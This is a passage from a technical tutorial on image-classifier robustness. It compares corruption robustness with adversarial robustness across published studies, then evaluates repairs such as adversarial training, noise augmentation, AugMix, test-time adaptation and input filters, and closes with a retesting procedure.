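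Rossolini also compared error rates with the network's confidence in its answer on the clean image. When the noise leaned only slightly towards the attack (κ = 5), the images with high error rates were mostly those the network had classified with low confidence. The network rarely misclassified high-confidence images under this noise, though many were still vulnerable to attack. Low confidence may therefore help a tester find images at risk from noise, but it won't identify all those at risk from an attack.

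### Why both results can be true

Ford and colleagues found that if a classifier makes errors in noise, there are also errors close to the image, while Rossolini found that noise as large as an attack seldom causes errors. The linear formula explains both findings. The table shows four changes applied to a 224-pixel image that is 0.23 away from a flat boundary.

| Change | ℓ2 length | Movement towards the boundary | Chance of an error |
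|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with σ = 0.1 | 38.8 | Random, standard deviation 0.1 | 1% |
| Noise rescaled to length 1 | 1 | Random, standard deviation 0.0026 | Practically zero |
| The same noise leaning towards the attack, κ = 19.7 | 1 | About 0.05 | Practically zero |
| Attack of length 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Noise with σ = 0.1 is almost 39 times as long as this attack, and more than six times as long as any ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. Only a small component of the noise points towards the boundary, so the noise has to be that large to cause errors. A tester who wants to predict nearby errors should therefore use large noise and the formula, rather than noise the same size as the attack.

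The table also casts doubt on Rossolini's conclusion that PGD succeeds mainly in extremely narrow regions. In this example the error region fills half of image space, yet noise biased towards the attack direction still misses it. A low error rate at the reference κ is expected from a short step in a space with many dimensions, so it is weak evidence of the error region's size. The differences between attacks are more informative. PGD keeps raising the loss after the first error, so its final direction may be far from the shortest route to the boundary.

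### Blur, contrast and masks

Gaussian noise spreads over every direction, so some of it always points towards the nearest boundary. Lowering the contrast of a photograph moves it in only one direction, towards a plain image of its average colour. In the earlier example, keeping 40% of the contrast changed three grey pixels by +30, 0 and −30. This change has no effect on a linear classifier that depends on the sum of the three values, however close the boundary is, but all of it affects the output of one that depends on the difference between the first pixel and the last.

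A fixed blur or a mask in a fixed place also changes each photograph in only one way, which either causes an error or doesn't, so there is no error rate to put into the formula, and the isoperimetric inequality doesn't apply. Experiments are needed to find out whether robustness to attacks carries over to these corruptions.

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) tested this with ResNet-18 networks that sorted ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They applied ten kinds of random or fixed change to the photographs and calculated what share of its accuracy on unaltered images each network kept. The table shows eight of the ten.

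| Change | Ordinary network | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 81% | 95% |
| Blur | 78% | 94% |
| Square masks | 95% | 94% |
| Lower contrast | 87% | 75% |
| Brightness | 94% | 87% |
| Colour | 72% | 69% |
| Shift | 89% | 81% |
| Rotation | 94% | 91% |
| Mean of all ten | 85% | 85% |

Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks are independent, but only their average result supports this. Adversarial training made the network much more robust to noise and blur, had almost no effect on its robustness to masking, and made it less robust to changes in contrast and brightness. These effects happened to cancel out across the ten corruptions tested. Noise and blur make up almost half of ImageNet-C, so the same network might well look more robust on that benchmark. The CIFAR-10-C results for Ford and colleagues' adversarially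 trained network fit this pattern.

Laugros and colleagues also tested whether training on image changes protects a network against adversarial attacks. A network trained on all ten changes kept 97% of its clean accuracy under them, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. Under white-box PGD, it kept 1% and the ordinary network kept 0%.

The attacks may have been too strong to reveal an improvement, so that result doesn't necessarily contradict the link between noise and nearby errors, even though Gaussian noise was one of the ten changes. If the boundary is flat, cutting a photograph's error rate in noise from 19% to 4% doubles the distance to the nearest error, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.2. Even the weakest attack in this test allowed an ℓ2 change of about 1.9 for a 224-pixel image, so both networks would fail. Plotting accuracy against much smaller attack sizes would show whether the errors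 had moved farther away.

### Scores across many models

Someone choosing between finished models needs to know whether those that do well on corruptions also do well under attack. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by comparing the two orders:

ρ = 1 − 6Σr² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of models and r is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

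*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C and accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255 for 19 adversarially trained ImageNet models. Ranking the models from best to worst on each measure gives almost the same order. The squared rank differences sum to 18, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 108/6,840 = 0.98.

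However, ranking the same models by clean accuracy predicts the AutoAttack order nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.97. The larger and newer networks did better on all three tests. For models like these, the corruption score adds little information beyond clean accuracy.

The relationship usually reverses when an ordinary network is compared with its adversarially trained version. In the table, the ImageNet-C score is 100 minus mCE, so higher is better.

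| Architecture | ImageNet-C score, ordinary | ImageNet-C score, adversarially trained | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 34.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 55.4 | 40.7 | 60.1% |
| Swin-B | 45.6 | 39.3 | 57.3% |
| ViT-B | 34.3 | 36.6 | 49.7% |

Adversarial training made all four networks more robust to attacks but made three of them worse on corrupted images. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off within every architecture except ViT. A study that pools ordinary and adversarially trained models mixes a positive relationship between the two kinds of robustness with a negative one, and these can cancel out.

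This may partly explain the results of the largest comparison. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models and found no significant rank correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks. The negative correlation appeared only in convolutional networks trained on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, not in those trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

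In some comparisons of training methods, the scores for noise and adversarial attack rise or fall together, but in others they diverge. Each score is the share of clean accuracy that the models kept under noise or attack. The attacks were FGSM and PGD at 8/255.

| Change from standard training | Models in each group | Score under attack | Score on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set (transformers) | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
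| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Training without labels first, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images together | 13 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| "A1", a long modern training recipe | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 |

Only the last change in corruption score is significant at the 5% level, and it is strange. The A1 models never trained on attacks, yet they scored almost as well under attack as the adversarially trained models did, while classifying only about 5% of corrupted images correctly. Scoring well under gradient attacks but very poorly on corruptions is a reason to suspect gradient masking. Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions in their study overall, which is some evidence against gradient masking. If most of the A1 models are convolutional, they could also account for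 much of the negative correlation among convolutional models.

Differences in training can distort comparisons between architectures too. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, trained 49 architectures with closely matched settings. The five best on ImageNet-C were all convolutional networks, and the five best under AutoAttack were all transformers. But the shared settings suited transformers badly. A training recipe designed for ViT-B/16 raised its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 41.5, level with the 41.4 of ResNet-50 under the shared settings. Hesse and colleagues compared published models of similar size and found that transformers did better on corruptions as well.

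Both scores depend heavily on the choice of test. Tang and colleagues found that DeiT, a transformer, beat ResNeXt under PGD at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) evaluated all 6,466 distinct networks in a catalogue of small designs, trained in the same way on CIFAR-10. The rankings on different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated, so a design that handled one corruption well often did poorly on another. A tester who wants to replace an attack with a test that needs less compute should therefore compare one named corruption with one attack at a stated perturbation size, using models trained in the same way as the one under test.

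## Repairing a classifier and testing it again

A repair can change the images a classifier trains on, the numbers stored inside it, or the images it later classifies. Most repairs lower accuracy on some kinds of images, so a tester has to compare the original and repaired models on clean, corrupted and attacked images.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the program attacks each batch of training images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked copies. It looks for the weights that minimise

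average over training images of max loss(x + δ), where δ is any change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah and Raj (2023) trained a small ResNet this way on ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 2/255. Its average accuracy under white-box attacks of several sizes was 43.5%, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary network. Accuracy on clean images fell from 70.3% to 61.3%, and accuracy on corrupted images barely changed, from 33.6% to 34.2%.

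The adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested did better than an ordinary one on average on CIFAR-10-C, but the gains were uneven. Its accuracy averaged 77.8% on three kinds of noise, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary network, and 81.8% on five kinds of blur, compared with 74.6%. Frosted-glass blur accounts for about four fifths of the blur gain. The adversarially trained network was slightly worse on defocus and motion blur. It was much worse on severe contrast reduction, as described earlier, and on the most severe fog, where its accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 76.6%.

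The likely reason, as the frequency experiments suggested, is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and rely on coarse detail, which fog and contrast reduction alter most.

The size of the attack budget used in training may add to the loss in accuracy. At the highest severity, CIFAR-10-C keeps 15% of the contrast, so a patch 50 steps brighter than the average becomes only 7.5 steps brighter. An attack with the usual budget of 8 steps could erase a difference that small, so a network that learns to withstand the attack can't depend on such differences.

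### Smaller training budgets

Most published models trained on attacks use budgets chosen for security tests. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), tried much smaller budgets on a ResNet-18. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the standard one, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% under ordinary training to 83.4%. The standard budget of 0.5 gave 79.4%, and a budget of 1 gave 73.7%. The pattern was similar for ℓ∞ budgets, with 82.7% at 1/255 and 73.8% at 8/255. Ford and colleagues found a gain at 8/255, but they tested a larger network with different training settings.

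Training with a smaller budget reduces clean accuracy less. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.6%. It also takes less computation, because one attack step per image is enough. Training took 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training. The network also withstood ℓ2 attacks of up to 0.5 much better than the ordinary one, although a developer mainly concerned with attacks of that size would train with a larger budget.

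Small budgets reduce the loss of accuracy on low-contrast images but don't eliminate it. Accuracy was 76.4% with ordinary training, 72.3% with a budget of 0.01, 63.5% with 0.1 and 50.5% with 0.5. The best budget also depended on the corruption. It was about 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

The benefit was much smaller on larger images. On ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, adversarial training with the best ℓ2 budget raised accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 48.4%. Shah and Raj found a similar result, and Liu and colleagues found that larger budgets made three of four ImageNet architectures worse on corruptions. Adversarial training therefore helps little against corruptions on ImageNet, even when it works well against attacks.

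Web-scale training data might change this. The vision transformer that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on attacked web images probably has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet of the models described here. But web collections contain blurred and noisy pictures, so a good ImageNet-C score could come from those pictures rather than from adversarial training. A fair test would use LAION-C or newly made distortions to compare the model with the same transformer trained on the same images without attacks.

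Adversarial training can also change which clues a network uses. If most of the waterbirds in a training set appear against water, for example, a network can rely on the background instead of the bird. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a simple mathematical model with one reliable clue (the bird) and one misleading clue (the background). Training on attacked data could increase dependence on the background when that was the easier clue to learn. It could also reduce that dependence with ℓ∞ changes and a moderate link between bird and background. They tested the theory only on synthetic data, but their results are a good reason to include unusual backgrounds when retesting an adversarially trained model.

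### Training on noise

Gaussian augmentation adds new random noise to the training images each time they are used. Ford and colleagues drew the noise level, σ, at random between zero and a maximum. With a maximum of 0.1, their CIFAR-10 network averaged 88.1% on the three kinds of noise, more than the adversarially trained network, but only 76.5% on blur and even less on contrast. With a maximum of 0.4, average accuracy over all corruptions fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's 76.3%.

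The same method raised Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6% when the corrupted images stayed in memory. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75.9% to 74.2%.

Noise training improves robustness to attacks only moderately, partly because it seems to leave errors close to many images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images still had an error rate of at least 0.1% under this noise. If the decision boundary is roughly flat, each of these images has an error within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × 3.09 = 0.31, well inside the standard attack limit of 0.5. More training on the same images may not help, since a network at σ = 0.15 already classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

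### Overfitting to one noise level

A network trained at a single noise level can do worse on images with less noise than it was trained on. Noise with σ = 0.05 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77, and almost every noisy copy is close to that distance from the original. If every training image has this noise added, the training data includes almost nothing at shorter distances, and a low loss at a distance of 2.77 doesn't guarantee a low loss at 1.

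Kireev and colleagues measured this by testing such a network at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. Its loss was lowest near the training level and rose at lower and higher levels. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, probably because it uses much smaller changes and its objective covers every change up to the maximum allowed size.

A simple remedy is to add noise to only half the images in each batch. The best network trained this way had 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% for the best network trained with noise on every image. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every image lowered accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 46.7%, while adding it to half the images raised accuracy to 55.2%. The remedy was incomplete, since a network trained with noise at σ = 0.5 on half the images still had a loss about 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.2 as at σ = 0.45.

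These averages overstate how much noise training helps with other corruptions, because 3 of the 15 test corruptions are noise. Without those three, the averages on CIFAR-10-C are 80.1% for ordinary training, 79.4% with noise on every image, 83.9% with noise on half, and 83.8% for adversarial training at ℓ2 0.1. Adding noise to every image therefore did not improve the average on the other corruptions, and the half-noise network's lead over the adversarially trained one comes almost entirely from the three noise tests.

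### Mixed augmentation

If training on one change makes a network depend too much on whatever that change leaves intact, training on a wider mixture should help. Yin and colleagues tested this idea with AutoAugment, a set of image changes that its developers had chosen to improve accuracy on clean images. It improved accuracy on nearly every corruption in CIFAR-10-C and gave the best overall result of their six models. But some of its operations change contrast and brightness, so the model had trained on some of the kinds of change used in the test.

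AugMix puts an image through several short chains of operations, such as rotation or reducing the number of colour levels, and blends the results with the original:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the altered copies, and the program draws the weights at random, with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, and the copies have 80, 140 and 120. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their blend is 106. If m is 0.6, the final value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 106 = 102.4. Blending produces a wide variety of images without changing the original too much. The full method also adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for giving different outputs for the clean and altered versions.

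Kireev and colleagues used AugMix without the extra term. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 74.6% to 86.9%, with almost no loss on clean images (95.1% to 95.0%). On ImageNet-100, accuracy under corruption rose from 47.5% to 52.3%, but accuracy on paintings, sketches and other renditions fell from 33.2% to 31.5%.

They did not attack the AugMix models. AugMix does not search for harmful changes, so its corruption score is not evidence that the models resist changes found by such a search. The network that Laugros and colleagues trained on ten kinds of image change kept only 1% of its accuracy under PGD, which suggests that a strong attack would also defeat a network trained only with AugMix.

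Augmentation and adversarial training can be combined. Kireev and colleagues developed a version of adversarial training that makes small worst-case changes to the outputs of several layers as well as to the image. Adding it to AugMix raised accuracy to 88.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 54.8% on ImageNet-100-C, again with almost no change in clean accuracy.

### Keeping the stable filters

Yang and colleagues' experiments with stable and unstable filters, described earlier, led to a repair called Suppress and Diversify. During the first few epochs of training, the program compares the early filters' responses to clean images and to corrupted copies. It keeps the half of the filters whose responses change least, replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it kept, and continues ordinary training. The comparison adds about 0.3 seconds to an epoch that takes 38 minutes.

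For a ResNet-50, this method lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.4, but clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. On the less familiar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, the error fell only from 79.4 to 78.2. When Yang and colleagues added the method to AugMix, the error fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. Testing on ImageNet-C alone would have missed this loss. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, the gain was about three points on both sets, so the repair doesn't always depend on familiar corruptions.

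### Adapting at test time

Recomputing the averages stored for batch normalisation, the method used earlier to diagnose errors, can also repair a classifier without new training. Schneider and colleagues found that it fails on mixed corruptions and doesn't help networks trained on web-scale data.

Normalising with a batch's own statistics can also cause errors if the batch is unrepresentative. Suppose a stripe filter normally has an average response of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and zebras produce a response of 2.0. With the stored values, the normalised response to a zebra is (2.0 − 0.5)/1 = 1.5. If every image in the batch is a zebra, the recomputed average is 2.0 and the normalised response is 0, so the filter's evidence for "zebra" disappears. In a very small batch, a few unusual images can dominate the average. An attacker who can add images to a batch can also influence the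 classifier's answers for the other images.

Other methods adjust the weights as well. Tent, for example, changes them to reduce the entropy of the classifier's output, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. In tests by Yang and colleagues at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, recomputing the averages alone gave 31.5% accuracy, Tent gave 37.3% and the best of eight methods gave 42.2%.

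Lowering a classifier's entropy can make it more confident in a wrong answer. If it gives a noisy panda a probability of 0.6 for "gibbon" and 0.4 for "panda", changing these to 0.9 and 0.1 roughly halves the entropy. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that the gap between confidence and accuracy tripled as Tent adapted a network to CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise. They propose measuring confidence by slightly changing the averages and spreads of early features and counting how often the answer stays the same. This lowered the calibration error by 13 percentage points on average compared with earlier methods. The method gives better warning of wrong answers but doesn't correct them, and it can't repair a model that has collapsed during adaptation.

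### Filtering the input

A filter can be used to remove the damage before the image reaches the classifier. This works best when the type of damage is known, as with the noise filter that Hosseini and colleagues matched to impulse noise. But it fails if the filter removes detail that the classifier needs. For example, Yin and colleagues' coarse-detail filter improved accuracy on blurred images but reduced it on clean, foggy and low-contrast ones.

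An attacker who knows about a filter can choose changes that pass through it. Suppose the filter is the ¼, ½, ¼ blur used earlier, and an attack changes a row of pixels by +4, −4, +4, −4 and so on. The blur reduces each change to 0, so the defence appears to work. If the attacker instead changes every pixel by +4, the blur leaves all the changes at +4. Both attacks use the same ℓ∞ budget, but testers will search for the second pattern only if they include the filter in the model they attack.

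In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) combined a bilateral filter with Gaussian noise during both training and use. They argue that the filter pulls an attacked image back towards a natural one, which fails if the nearest error is very close to the original. The noise, in their account, moves the attacked image in a random direction, which often takes it out of a narrow error region but not out of a wide one.

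Under an ℓ∞ attack of about 8/255, a small CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 0.2% without a defence, 1.0% with the filter, 25.5% with noise and 36.5% with both. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. But when the attack averaged its gradient over many random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 12.0% with noise and 18.9% with both. About half of the apparent protection was therefore due to the first attack not accounting for randomness.

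The combination also helped networks trained on attacks, raising a Wide ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.4% to 73.1%, or to 70.9% when the attack averaged over the noise. Stalder and colleagues report that their largest model scored 74.3%, compared with 73.7% for Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, while using about 35% as much training computation. Its score fell to 73.0% under the averaging attack, which removes the lead, and its clean accuracy was 90.1% compared with 93.7%, so the saving in computation is a better argument for the method than its record accuracy under attack.

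They also designed an attack that starts from the filtered image and leaves out the noise, so the filter can't obscure the gradient. The defence still helped against this attack, but its extra advantage at large budgets disappeared. They attribute that earlier advantage to gradient masking.

Shah and Raj's R-Blur imitates human peripheral vision. It adds noise to the image, then blurs it and weakens its colours, both increasingly with distance from a chosen point. The classifier averages its predictions over five such points. On ImageNet, R-Blur raised accuracy on corrupted images from 33.6% to 39.0% and accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 17.2%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 70.3% to 60.5%. In their tests on ten classes, removing the noise did the most harm, and using a uniform blur in place of the varying one helped very little.

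Shah and Raj left Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur out of the corruption test because both resemble R-Blur. They kept similar corruptions such as shot noise and defocus blur, so some of the 5.4-point gain may come from the model's familiarity with these kinds of distortion.

### The repairs side by side

Each entry gives the figure before and after the repair. Corruption results are accuracies, except those marked mCE, where lower is better. A dash means the comparison did not include that test.

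| Repair | Model and dataset | Corruptions | Under attack | Main cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.3% → 80.9% | Improved | Severest contrast: 85.7% → 55.3% | Ford and colleagues, 2019 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 0.1 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.6% → 83.4% | Improved | Clean: 95.1% → 93.6% | Kireev and colleagues, 2021 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 2/255 | ResNet-18 variant, ImageNet | 33.6% → 34.2% | 0.1% → 43.5% | Clean: 70.3% → 61.3% | Shah and Raj, 2023 |
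| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | Inception v3, ImageNet | 45.0% → 52.6% | Moderately improved | Contrast: 45.2% → 39.0% | Ford and colleagues, 2019 |
| Noise on half the images | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.6% → 85.0% | — | Clean: 95.1% → 93.2% | Kireev and colleagues, 2021 |
| AugMix, without its extra loss term | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.6% → 86.9% | — | Clean: 95.1% → 95.0% | Kireev and colleagues, 2021 |
| Stable filters | ResNet-50, ImageNet | mCE 76.7 → 72.4 | — | Clean: 75.7% → 74.5% | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
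| Recomputed averages | ResNet-50, ImageNet | mCE 76.7 → 62.2 | — | Needs batches with one kind of damage | Schneider and colleagues, 2020 |
| R-Blur | ResNet-18 variant, ImageNet | 33.6% → 39.0% | 0.1% → 17.2% | Clean: 70.3% → 60.5% | Shah and Raj, 2023 |
| Noise and bilateral filter | Wide ResNet trained on attacks, CIFAR-10 | — | 64.4% → 70.9% | 80 filter passes per image | Stalder and colleagues, 2026 |

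The rows use different models, test images and attacks, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean that repair is better. Many of the corruption repairs have no attack result, so a developer who needs both kinds of robustness has to run the missing test.

### Retesting

Choosing a repair's settings by its test score makes the score too optimistic. Kireev and colleagues, for example, chose each training budget and noise level by its accuracy on the same corruptions they reported. The effect is probably small beside a gain of nine points, but it could easily matter for a gain of one. The following procedure keeps some tests out of the repair:

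1. **Divide the tests before starting.** Put whole families of corruption in the final test. If the repair adds Gaussian noise, shot noise is no longer new to the model. Blur and contrast changes can go in the final test if nothing in the repair resembles them. For AugMix and similar methods, include ImageNet-C-bar or newly made corruptions.
2. **Choose the settings on separate images.** Use only the development corruptions and attacks to choose the noise level, training budget or filter strength. Then fix the model.
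3. **Run the original and repaired models on the same files.** Report clean accuracy and every corruption at every severity. Check contrast and fog even if the average has improved, because both noise training and adversarial training can damage them.
4. **Attack the complete system.** Include any filter, and average over any randomness. Run gradient attacks and Square Attack at several budgets, and add an attack designed for this particular repair.
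5. **Use an attack that the repair did not train on.** After ℓ∞ training, try an ℓ2 attack, the worst rotation on a grid and an adversarial patch. If accuracy rises only under the training attack, the repair is narrow.
6. **Test adaptation in realistic batches.** Use the batch size, mixture of classes and mixture of damage expected in service. If the method changes the weights, also test a long sequence of images, since errors can build up.
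7. **Compare the answers image by image.** Suppose that on 1,000 images the repair corrects 60 errors and causes 40 new ones. The net gain is 20 images, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10 images, or 1 point. The 40 new errors may matter more than the average if they all come from one class.

If the model fails the final test and the developer changes the repair in response, the corruptions and attacks in that test have become part of the model's development, so the next version needs to be tested on new ones.
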